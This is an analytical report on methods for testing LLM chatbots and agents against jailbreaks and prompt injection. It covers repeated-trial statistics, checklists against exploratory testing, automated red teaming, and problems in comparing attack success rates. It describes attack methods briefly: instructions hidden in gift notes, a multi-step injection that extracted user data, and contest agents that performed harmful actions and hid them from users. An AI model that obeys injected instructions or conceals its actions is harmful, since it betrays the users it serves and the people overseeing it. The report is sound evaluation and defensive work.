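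Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without any jailbreak. With one try each, none succeeded according to any of three judging methods. When they asked for 100 answers to each request, half of the requests succeeded at least once according to a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. All 50 did according to a method that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, though some of those answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

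Probably not all of the flagged replies are real failures, and fewer than half may be, so somebody should read them before the report calls them failures. If the judge flags six replies out of 1,000, a person can check the six in a few minutes. The tester should also read a sample of the unflagged replies in case the judge has missed successful attacks.

### Many wordings or many repeats?

Repeating one prompt many times tests only that wording, so the tester also has to decide how many wordings to try. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reworded harmful requests without changing their meaning and put every version to five models. Testing only the standard wording missed new unsafe answers in 5 to 13 percent of cases, and no single way of rewording was always the most dangerous. Repeating the same wording changed nothing in that experiment,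 so the difference came from the rewording. The paper suggests planning for about three versions of each request.

A tester with 300 tries could write 300 versions of the gift note and send each one once. If all of them failed, the bound of 1 percent would apply to the average success rate of notes like the tester's, which is closer to what the shop wants to know than a bound on one note. The test could still miss an unusually good note, because a note that works 10 percent of the time will fail on a single try nine times out of ten.

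A sensible compromise is to try many versions first and then repeat the most promising, such as a note that made the chatbot mention a change of address before refusing it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to allocate repeated trials, because a prompt that doesn't fail in a few tries may still fail in later ones. Choosing which versions to repeat takes judgement, which restores some of the inventive work that critics say checklists displace.

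### What a guide can ask for

Defenders can accept this arithmetic, because a guide can require repetition. OWASP already does, and adds that testers shouldn't dismiss a rare but serious outcome just because they seldom saw it. But in its prompt injection procedure, it tells them only to run the test "multiple times". Three tries would satisfy that instruction, and even if all three passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 63 percent.

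A stricter guide could base the number of test tries on the harm and on how many tries an attacker is likely to get. The shop can influence how many tries an attacker gets. If the chatbot locked an account after five suspicious messages, then after 100 clean test tries the worst case would be a 14 percent chance of a successful attack per account, compared with near certainty for a thief with 300 tries. A determined thief could still open more accounts.

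The extra computing needed to repeat tests is seldom the obstacle. In Broadwater's set-up, each try used about 1,800 tokens, including judging, so 1,000 tries on each of ten items would use about 18 million. For a simple chatbot, that would probably cost little compared with a tester's daily fee, though a product that calls many tools would use more tokens.

Defenders' second reply is that many items don't need repetition. The refund program applies its thirty-day limit the same way every time, so one request sent directly to that program is enough to test each case the rule should distinguish, such as an order exactly thirty days old, an order one day older, or another customer's order. The tester should rerun these tests whenever the code changes. Ordinary software also has a few intermittent faults, such as those that appear when two refund requests arrive at the same instant, but testers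 have long known about them.

Using an AI system to test for a flaw that is always present reintroduces chance. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four AI models each attack the same deliberately vulnerable system, which included a practice web shop, 100 times. The system never changed, yet the best model fully exploited it in 85 runs and the worst in only 25. A buyer who pays for one automated run by an attacker like the worst of these has a 75 percent chance of not seeing the flaw's full extent.

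Most items on the shop's list have a part that calls for fixed checks and a part that calls for repeated tries.

| Listed risk | Check once per case, without the model | Repeat and report a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Does the order system ask the customer to confirm a new address? | How often does the chatbot obey instructions in gift notes? |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Does the order lookup refuse other customers' records? | How often does the chatbot reveal private data it has already received? |
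| Excessive agency | Does the refund program refuse a late refund? | How often does the chatbot request a refund that nobody asked for? |
| Supply chain | Does any component have a known flaw? | Little to repeat, but a new model means redoing this whole column |
| Data and model poisoning | Who can edit the help pages? | How often does a planted page change the answers? |
| Unbounded consumption | Does the software stop after a set number of tool calls? | How often does an ordinary question set off a long series of calls? |
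| Misinformation | Almost nothing | How often is the warranty answer wrong? |
| Hidden context exposure | Do the instructions contain any passwords? | How often does the chatbot reveal its instructions? |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Does a customer's search return staff documents? | Little |
| Improper output handling | Does the web page make code in a reply harmless? | Little, if the page does |

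A good result in the middle column reduces the number of tries needed for the right-hand column. Once the tester has confirmed that the refund program refuses late refunds, a chatbot that occasionally promises one is an embarrassment or perhaps a legal nuisance, so 100 tries may be enough. The same applies to the hidden instructions if they contain nothing worth stealing.

There is almost no fixed check for misinformation, because no program can reliably tell whether a reply about the warranty is true. The shop could have the chatbot quote the warranty page word for word, so that ordinary software could handle part of the problem. Otherwise the shop's only evidence is an error rate, measured on one version of the model with questions like the ones its customers ask.

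## Do checklists help or narrow the people who use them?

A machine can send the same gift note a hundred times, but someone has to think of the note first. Defenders of checklists expect a list to help weak testers, who might never have considered gift notes, while critics expect it to keep strong testers from trying something better. Both could be right, since they have different testers in mind.

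An experiment could test both predictions. Researchers would plant faults in a chatbot, only some of which a guide covers, and give testers of varying skill the same number of days to find them. Half the testers, chosen at random, would get the guide. If the defenders are right, novices with the guide should find more of the listed faults. If the critics are right, experts with the guide should find fewer of the unlisted ones. The experiment would also need a group that gets only a reminder to look for security problems, because people learn from a list both that security matters and where to look.

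Researchers have run parts of this experiment on ordinary software. Their results are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

### Reminding people to look

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of a security reminder separately from the effect of a checklist. The study asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that registered users for a web service. The researchers had planted two faults. When a database error occurred, the code copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

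The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. The longer checklist had 22 items from OWASP's 78-item list for code reviewers, and the shorter one had seven items, all relevant to this code. Both checklists covered the planted faults.

| What reviewers received | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
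| An instruction to look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The instruction and the 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The instruction and the seven-item checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Of the 33 reviewers who were told nothing about security, 8 (24 percent) found at least one fault, compared with 84 (72 percent) of the 117 who received the instruction. The instruction increased the odds of finding a fault eightfold. The checklists produced no further detectable improvement.

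The reviewers' comments suggest some reasons. One who missed the MD5 fault had considered the method and "estimated during the review that it was a good choice". A checklist can prompt such a reviewer to ask whether the method is strong, but they still have to know the answer. A few people ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review. Others benefited, including one who overlooked the logged password until a checklist item led them to recheck the code. Of the 76 reviewers with a checklist, 32 called it helpful, though ten said they could have found the faults without it.

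With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. It also couldn't show whether a list narrows anyone's search, because both planted faults were on both lists. Braz and colleagues review earlier experiments on checklists for inspecting software, some of which found that checklists helped and others no significant difference.

Reviewing code also differs from attacking a live chatbot. A reviewer can read every line, and the fault is there each time they look, while an attacker may see only the replies and may have to repeat an attempt many times. An attacker can also learn something from each refusal. A list could therefore help an attacker more than a reviewer, by showing that outsiders can reach the model through gift notes. It could also do an attacker more harm, if moving on to the next item means not following up on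 what the last few replies revealed.

The reminder may matter more to the shop's own developers than to a hired penetration tester, who already knows to look for security problems. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, asked 182 practitioners what kinds of issue they focused on when reviewing code, and only nine mentioned security. Once the survey raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it. If the shop's developers work through OWASP's guide themselves, much of the benefit may come from spending an afternoon thinking about attackers, regardless of which items it contains.

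### Writing the tests first

Software testers have long debated a similar choice between scripted and exploratory testing. In scripted testing, they write down the steps and expected results before they start, while in exploratory testing they invent each test based on the previous ones, with at most a short brief about what to cover. A script is usually more detailed than a checklist, but with both, testers decide what to try before seeing how the product behaves.

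*Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes two experiments in which students tested software with and without scripts. In the first, published in 2007, 79 students looked for defects in a text editor, some of which the researchers had planted. Each student spent one 90-minute session following scripts they had written beforehand and another exploring the editor without scripts. They found an average of 6.37 defects with scripts and 7.04 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Each student had also spent about seven hours writing the scripts, and the scripted sessions produced twice as many false reports. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 51 students and no strict time limit, the students again found similar numbers of defects both ways, and exploring took less effort.

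In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues used the same text editor but made the scripted testers write their tests within the 90 minutes. The exploratory testers found an average of 8.3 defects each, and the scripted testers found 1.8. The exploratory testers also found 30 defects that appeared only when a tester combined three or more inputs or actions, while the scripted testers found almost none.

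This experiment included 46 students and 24 practitioners, and it gives some evidence that scripts don't help weaker testers more. The median student found six defects by exploring and one with a script, while the median practitioner found nine by exploring and 2.5 with a script.

However, these testers wrote their own scripts, whereas defenders of guides expect beginners to benefit from tests that experts have already written. The experiments show that writing tests down takes time that a tester could spend testing, but they don't measure how much beginners gain from using experts' tests.

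### Medical records, with opposite results

A study of web security is more relevant, because its scripts were based on an OWASP standard for web applications. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) tested OpenMRS, a medical records system used in several countries. Students and researchers turned the standard into 131 step-by-step tests. Separately, 62 students explored the system for three hours each.

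Scripted testing found 37 faults, and exploratory testing found 185. Student teams reported finding 0.69 faults an hour with scripts and 2.22 by exploring. Scripted testing found faults in nine categories of OWASP's Top 10 for web applications, compared with seven for exploratory testing, but the two extra categories came from a single fault that counted under both. More usefully, scripted testing found 11 faults that exploratory testing and all the automated scanners missed.

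Elder and colleagues repeated earlier work by Austin and colleagues, who had tested three other medical records systems and got the opposite result. The table compares the two studies. "Injection" here means ordinary attacks in which typed text runs as code, not prompt injection.

| Kind of fault | Elder, scripted | Elder, exploratory | Austin, scripted | Austin, exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
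| Injection | 5 | 119 | 17 | 8 |
| Login and identity | 13 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Security logging | 3 | 9 | 99 | 0 |
| Everything else | 16 | 47 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 37 | 185 | 136 | 13 |

Most of the reversal in the scripted results comes from the choice of tests. Of Austin's 137 scripted tests, 58 checked whether the system kept proper records of what users did, and it often didn't. Elder's team had only five such tests. The scripted tests found many problems in the areas their writers had chosen to cover, which is a reason to look at how a guide distributes its tests before counting its findings.

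Austin had six people explore one system for a combined 30 hours and one person explore each of the others for about 15 hours. One of the lone explorers found nothing. Defenders of guides fear this outcome when a client hires a single tester and trusts that person's intuition, though the result may reflect the system as much as the tester.

Exploring without a list didn't guarantee a broad search either. Of the 185 faults that Elder's students found by exploring, 100 were cross-site scripting, in which text that an attacker enters runs as code in another user's browser. The students found these in a short time. The hurried testers in Feffer and colleagues' cases, who also weren't following a list, kept returning to areas where harmful answers came easily.

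The exploratory testers in Elder's study, however, had already spent much of the course turning the OWASP standard into tests, and by the end they knew both the system and the common kinds of fault. The study therefore compares following a script with exploring after having worked from one. Its result doesn't justify skipping the standard, which may be more useful as training than as instructions to follow during a test.

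### Experience and the terms of the job

The results of exploratory testing depend heavily on the tester, so it is important to know how good testers work. According to *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), researchers had done little empirical study of how penetration testers work.

In one of the few studies, Votipka and colleagues interviewed outside hackers and companies' own software testers. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) summarises the study as finding that the two groups followed a similar process, and that their different experience may explain their different results. A mix of experience improved the overall outcome. Similarly, Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a review of testing experiments in which combining different testers found more faults than combining different techniques. If the shop can afford a second test, it may gain more from a tester with a different background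 than from a second guide.

The type of job also limits how far testers look. In the interviews reported in *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), professionals distinguished searching for known vulnerabilities from hunting for new ones. On a routine scan of a company's internal network, they wouldn't spend days looking for an undiscovered flaw in a standard component, because that isn't what the client ordered. This supports the earlier suspicion that contracts may cause some of the narrowing that critics blame on checklists.

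The two kinds of work also help each other. When a hunter finds a new flaw, somebody can add a rule for it to a scanner so that less skilled testers can find it too. The shop could likewise add each successful gift note to the tests it runs after every change to the chatbot.

Practitioners who mix scripted and exploratory testing use each for a different purpose. *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017) used practitioners' ratings to recommend how to divide testing time. One recommendation was to spend 21 percent of the time on fully scripted tests, mainly to check requirements and make defects reproducible. The practitioners valued exploration for finding unknown defects and encouraging critical thinking. These findings show that testers would want time left after working through a checklist, but not that a checklist makes skilled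 testers worse.

### When software does the attacking

A company can also have software write the attacks, read the product's replies and try again. If that works well enough, a weak tester may no longer need a checklist written by an expert.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 30 challenges on a platform run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. Users attacked protected LLMs, for example by trying to extract a secret. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. They solved a challenge 69.5 percent of the time when they automated at least part of their attack, and 47.6 percent of the time when they did everything by hand.

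The comparison probably overstates the advantage of automation. Users chose their own methods, and people who write a program to solve a puzzle are likely to be more skilled and persistent than people who type a few messages and leave. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual ones averaged eight. In one challenge, a program needed 614 attempts, more than most people would make, to read a hidden database table called "concessions". The request that succeeded misspelled the name as "confessions".

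In another challenge, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by asking the model to write out the answer to a riddle. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. That comparison has the opposite bias, as Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, because people don't bother to automate a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

Nasr and colleagues warn that such contests are hard to interpret. Open competitions attract many beginners, so the average human result understates what human attackers can do, and software often makes orders of magnitude more attempts than people. In their own direct comparison, the human participants as a group beat the software.

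Still, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites evidence that the most capable models attack about as well as experienced human red teamers. It adds that software with access to a model's internal workings finds strange-looking inputs that people often miss. But software had not come up with some human-discovered tricks on its own, such as spreading a request over several messages or asking about something harmful in the past tense. Such tricks tend to work on many models, so they are good candidates for a shared collection.

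*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) also tested how much an automated attacker needs such a collection, using a system that can both use existing attacks and invent its own. The system succeeded 75 percent of the time with only human-written attacks and 78 percent with only its own. Combining the two raised the success rate, although the paper gives two figures for the result, 82 and 86 percent.

So weak testers probably depend much less than they used to on a written list of attack prompts, but they still need to know which parts of the product to test. If one of them points an automated attacker at the shop's chat window, the attacker may try thousands of messages there without ever sending a gift note or a direct request to the refund program. It also won't check whether a deleted help page is still in the search index unless somebody tells it to.

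Bullwinkel and colleagues divide the work similarly at Microsoft. Their team built PyRIT, a free tool that rewrites prompts, runs attack strategies and scores the replies, which lets them cover more risks than they could by hand. People still decide which risks matter and design attacks on whole systems. In one operation, the team wrote the prompt injections by hand. They first used injections in a language with little training data to discover a product's internal functions. They then planted an indirect injection that got the product to write a program using those functions, and ran the program to extract private user data.

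Judging the results also takes expertise. Microsoft's team found that AI models judge simple questions well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. For the shop, the most useful judge may be a developer who can check the order database to see whether a refund went out.

Most of these comparisons date from 2025, and models have become much more capable since. Automated attackers may now do more of the planning too, including finding routes into a product that nobody told them about. For now, the shop's two developers could use a published guide to decide which parts of the chatbot to attack and let software write the attacks, provided they run it more than once.

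## Can results from different testers be compared?

Suppose the shop gets offers from two suppliers to replace its chatbot. Each offer includes a report from a different testing firm, and both reports have "tested against the OWASP Top 10" on the cover. One gives an attack success rate of 3 percent and the other gives 30 percent. If a common list makes such reports comparable, as defenders of shared methods hope, the shop would pick the chatbot with the 3 percent rate.

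But the two firms could have got those figures from identical logs. If testers try each of 20 attack goals ten times and achieve six of them exactly once, the success rate is 3 percent by attempt (6 of 200) and 30 percent by goal (6 of 20). Neither firm misused the list, which names risks but doesn't specify how to count successes.

### Two conditions for a comparison

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by six Microsoft researchers, sets out when attack success rates can be compared. It treats each rate as an estimate. A tester who sends 200 attacks knows what happened to those 200, but the shop wants to know how often attacks of that kind would succeed in general. Comparing two products means comparing their general rates, which are both unknown.

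Their first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two unknown rates must be the same kind of quantity. In a drug trial, nobody would compare three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one, however many patients took part. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each test must measure the rate it is meant to measure. A test with poor inputs or a poor judge fails this condition even if both firms count in the same way. Error bars help with neither problem, because they show only how much a result might vary by chance if somebody repeated the same flawed test.

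The conditions apply only when people compare numbers. A single successful attack still justifies a repair.

### The best of 392 replies against one

Chouldechova and colleagues first criticize a comparison in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues on jailbreaking Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The paper compares GCG, which builds an adversarial suffix in 500 steps and adds it to the request, with Huang's own method, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control the model's random choices. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for their method, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

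For GCG, they collected one reply to each request, using the last string from the 500 steps. For their own method, they collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge assessed only that one. By the formula for repeated tries, a request that works one time in a hundred has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. The 0.89 therefore comes from the best of 392 replies, while the 0.31 comes from a single reply. A fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 tries, for instance by testing 392 of the strings it produced along the way. The published figures can't show which method would have done better in that comparison.

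Chouldechova and colleagues then measured how much repetition alone can achieve. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods, counting a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 tries worked. On Llama 2 7B, one of the most resistant models in that comparison, the best method scored 0.88 and most others scored below 0.6. Chouldechova's team sent the same 160 requests to that model without a jailbreak, 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and reached 0.83. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may therefore have come from repeated tries rather than from the methods themselves.

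The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so they aren't strictly comparable either, as Chouldechova and colleagues admit. Llama 2 is also an old model, and a thief typing into the shop's chat window can't turn the temperature up to 2.0. Temperature still matters for comparisons. In a related experiment on Llama 2, the average success rate of a single try stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, more requests had a small chance of success, so repeated tries succeeded on more of them. Two chatbots with the same single-try success rate can therefore differ greatly in how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

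Conversation length has a similar effect. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and up to 78.5 percent of the time over several turns. If one supplier's tester sent single messages and the other's held conversations, their reports on the same model could differ that much.

### Different inputs under one heading

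Even if both firms count in the same way, they may be testing for different things. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the rules forbids. Chouldechova's team checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden.

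The shop's two suppliers could easily have the same problem. To test for "excessive agency", one firm might ask the chatbot whether it can refund a forty-day-old order, and the other might tell it to issue the refund. A chatbot that says it can but has no power to issue refunds would fail the first firm's test and pass the second's.

Results for different risks within one report may not be comparable either. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody adjusts the inputs for difficulty across types of risk, so a model may face easy inputs for one risk and hard inputs for another. If a report gives failure rates of 2 percent for prompt injection and 12 percent for misinformation, a reader can't conclude that the model is weaker on misinformation.

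### A judge that is 80 percent right about both

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If *a* is the true success rate of single attempts, then

expected measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate, 0.5, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates in the table are calculated from these figures.

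| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of the successful attacks on A and raises more false alarms about B, so B looks worse. Using the same judge for both products didn't prevent this, and neither did checking its overall accuracy.

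The distortion is worse for well-defended products. If attacks on both systems really worked only 2 percent of the time, the same judge would report about 17 percent for A and 31 percent for B, and nearly all the reported successes would be false alarms.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rate as *a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For system A, that is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, which is correct. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the two error rates into the estimate in a more elaborate way, and notes that most existing methods either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections. When attacks seldom work, the correction is sensitive to small errors in those rates. In the 2 percent case, a tester who put A's false positive rate at 0.15 instead of 0.16 would calculate a true rate of 3.6 percent,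 nearly double the real one.

Judges treat products differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's particular way of staying safe for a harmful reply, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge put one attack's success rate at 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64 and 36 percent. A buyer looking for the safer of the two would have picked Haiku based on the first judge's scores and Sonnet based on the second's.

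*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four AI judges with 6,642 human verdicts on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the model and the attack. They would probably do better in ordinary tests, because the researchers saved labellers' time by keeping only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the judgements on doubtful replies determine whether a product scores 1 percent or 5 percent.

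### What two reports would need to share

The shop can use these findings to question its two suppliers. "Tested against the OWASP Top 10" settles none of the following.

| What must match | How two honest reports can differ |
|---|---|
| Inputs | One firm sends a public collection of attacks; the other writes gift notes for this chatbot |
| Number of tries | One firm tries each attack once and counts attempts; the other tries it 50 times and counts goals |
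| Judge | One firm has a model read the replies; the other looks in the order database |
| Access | One firm has only the chat window; the other can read the hidden instructions and call the refund program directly |
| Time | One firm has two days; the other has three weeks |
| System version | One firm tests the finished product with its filters on; the other tests an earlier version without them |

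Some mismatches are easy to fix. If both firms kept full logs, the shop could recount the successes by the same rule, although that wouldn't make up for attacks that a firm never sent. Without logs, the shop probably couldn't do the recount, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that even published research often defines the success rate ambiguously and omits the calculation from the accompanying code.

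Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, for example if a developer has trained the newer product on the test questions. They also argue that a valid comparison doesn't always require the same procedure. When testers check a service in Canada for toxic speech in English and French, they must use different inputs for the two languages but can share one definition of toxic speech.

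The same applies if the second supplier's chatbot has no gift notes but reads photos that customers upload. The testers would have to write different attacks for it, but they could still agree on what counts as success, such as a parcel going to a new address without its owner's consent, and on how much effort to spend. OWASP's list of risks doesn't specify either, although a testing guide could.

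The defenders' claim that results can be compared is strongest for fixed checks, where every competent tester should get the same answer. Two reports on such a check can be compared if each gives the request and the version. Results are hard to compare mostly on items where they depend on the model.

### A contest with shared rules

A public contest reported in March 2026 shows that a careful organiser can remove much of the problem. Gray Swan, a company that sells red-teaming tools, invited people to attack AI agents by indirect prompt injection through emails, web pages and code. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts in three weeks against 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios that included email assistants, shopping bots and coding agents. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing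 and also hid it from the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The contest met several of the conditions in the table. Every model faced the same rule for success and nearly all the same scenarios, although three models that couldn't read images skipped the scenarios that required it. The organisers asked for the AI companies' extra filters to be turned off. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, so an AI judge assessed only concealment.

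The contest's organisers let participants choose their own attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such contests because participants can adapt their attacks to each model, as real attackers do. This contest made models comparable without the fixed list of inputs that many defenders of checklists would have thought necessary.

But its percentages mean little outside the contest, because different tests and ways of counting can give very different but accurate figures for the same model. The Decoder reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single "very strong" attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases, ten attempts in 33.6 percent, and a hundred in 63 percent. The contest's figure of 0.5 percent was much lower partly because it included everyone's failed attempts. Opus 4.5 gave way at least once in 13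 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the contest's final results, or 35 percent.

Comparing one contest with the next is just as unreliable. In a 2025 challenge, Gray Swan (2025) recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, or about 3.4 percent. The rate across the whole 2026 contest was about 3.2 percent. The models, the scenarios and the rule for success had all changed, so the similar rates don't show that agents had barely improved.

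### Who attacked, and with what

The success rate per attempt also depends on who makes the attempts. If one model attracts a dozen experts and an equally resistant one attracts hundreds of beginners who each send a few hopeless messages, the second will look safer. With thousands of attempts on each, chance would explain little of the difference, so error bars wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Something like this could have happened in the contest. Participants didn't know which model was which, but they chose where to spend their time. About 50 of them accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000. Some models' totals also rose sharply partway through, perhaps because somebody found an attack that worked and reused it.

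The organisers checked whether uneven effort had skewed the results. Models that drew more participants didn't have systematically higher success rates, and the ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest. The number of participants doesn't measure their skill, though. Uneven effort is unlikely to explain the seventeenfold gap between the best and worst models, but it could explain the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3 percent.

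After the contest, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models, leaving out only attacks that a model couldn't process. This largely removed the differences in effort. Opus 4.5 still did best, with 2.5 percent of the attacks succeeding against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the worst in the contest, but two other models did worse in the rerun. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 51 and 53 percent of the time against the other two.

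This second test has its own bias. Most of the attacks were ones that had succeeded against the models that were easiest to beat, with 344 from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Opus 4.5. Gemini therefore faced hundreds of attacks that had already worked on it. Each attack also got only one try per model, and some failed even against the model they had originally beaten.

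The most useful result for buyers is that attacks transferred unevenly between models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time, though these figures are rough because there were only 44 such attacks. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Dziemian concludes that anyone who can break the strongest model can probably break the others.

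A testing firm that developed its attacks on a weak model could therefore send a thousand of them to one supplier's chatbot without success, while another firm broke an equally good chatbot with forty. The shop would learn more by asking each firm which other products its attacks had worked on than by counting the attacks.

### New attacks every quarter

Dziemian says Gray Swan plans quarterly updates through further contests, with new scenarios and the latest models. It published the scenarios and the judging system but held back most of the attacks to keep them useful for testing. The British and American government institutes got all the attacks, and each AI company got the attacks on its own models.

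The benchmark's first update has already made results harder to compare over time. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Claude Opus 5 2.0 percent of the time, on a benchmark built from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports 4.8 percent for Opus 5 on a larger edition with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The newer attacks probably explain part of the increase, but the test conditions also changed. In September, Gray Swan tested the Claude models with filters that passed some requests to an older model, which it hadn't done in July. Anthropic found no sign that this made them easier to attack.

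Fable 5.1 scored 1.0 percent in September, nearly four-fifths lower than Anthropic's older Opus 5 on the same edition of the test. Comparing it with Opus 5's July score of 2.0 percent would suggest that the risk had only halved. The same-edition comparison is possible only because Gray Swan ran the older model again. A client who commissions a test every year would also need last year's version rerun against this year's attacks, but that version may no longer be available.

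The September results also show how hard it is to rank different companies' models fairly. Contest participants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than models that weren't included. Anthropic now leaves out the models that were in the contest. It also says that other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards on, because Gray Swan tested them as the public gets them. In a separate test of coding agents, Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before it answered. Nobody could have spotted this mistake from the label, and it happened even though Gray Swan is a specialist and was running its own benchmark.

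The simplest way around most of these problems is for one tester to examine all the products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. Unlike a success rate, cost takes account of the number of tries, but it still depends on how good the tester is at finding cheap attacks. The shop could do the same on a small scale by paying one firm to spend two days testing each supplier's chatbot, with the same goals and the same check of the order database. The firm's percentages might not predict how either chatbot would fare against a determined thief, but a large difference between the two percentages would probably be real.

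## How clients come to believe more than was tested

Even a fair test can mislead people who never see the report. The shop might hire one good firm, get an accurate report with every limit listed, and find a few months later that a retailer, an insurer and several thousand customers believe something the report doesn't support.

The shop's ten single attempts show how this can happen. The testing firm reports no critical findings within the agreed scope. The project manager, who has room for one line about security on a slide, writes "passed independent security test". The web team puts "independently tested against the OWASP Top 10" on the sales page. When a large retailer's questionnaire asks whether an outsider has tested the chatbot, somebody at the shop ticks yes. The retailer's procurement officer concludes that the chatbot is secure, though nobody at the shop or the testing firm has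 said so.

| Step | What drops out | Who gains | Who may bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the scope | Routes that nobody will test, such as gift notes | The shop, which pays less, and the firm, which wins the contract | Customers whose accounts those routes can reach |
| Reporting no critical findings | How little one failed attempt proves | The firm, which finishes on time | The shop, if it takes the result at face value |
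| Summarising for managers | The scope, the limits and the version tested | The manager, who can launch on schedule | The developers, who may have to repair a live product |
| Selling | The date and the number of attempts | The sales team | Competitors who describe their own tests more carefully |
| Relying on the claim | The chance to ask for the report | The procurement officer, who has an answer on file | The retailer and its customers |

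The people in the third column decide what to write, and they benefit immediately. Any losses come later and fall mostly on people who had no say.

### The tested company picks the tester

The shop also chooses the testing firm and pays it. A firm that insists on a wider scope has to charge more, and a firm that reports serious problems a week before launch is unwelcome. Either firm could lose next year's contract.

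This matters less when the shop wants to find its own faults, because then a tester who never finds anything is a waste of money. It matters much more when the shop needs a report to show the retailer, because then it is paying for a report with no faults in it, and the cheapest honest way to get one is to keep the scope narrow. The penetration testers Knowles and colleagues interviewed had met both kinds of client.

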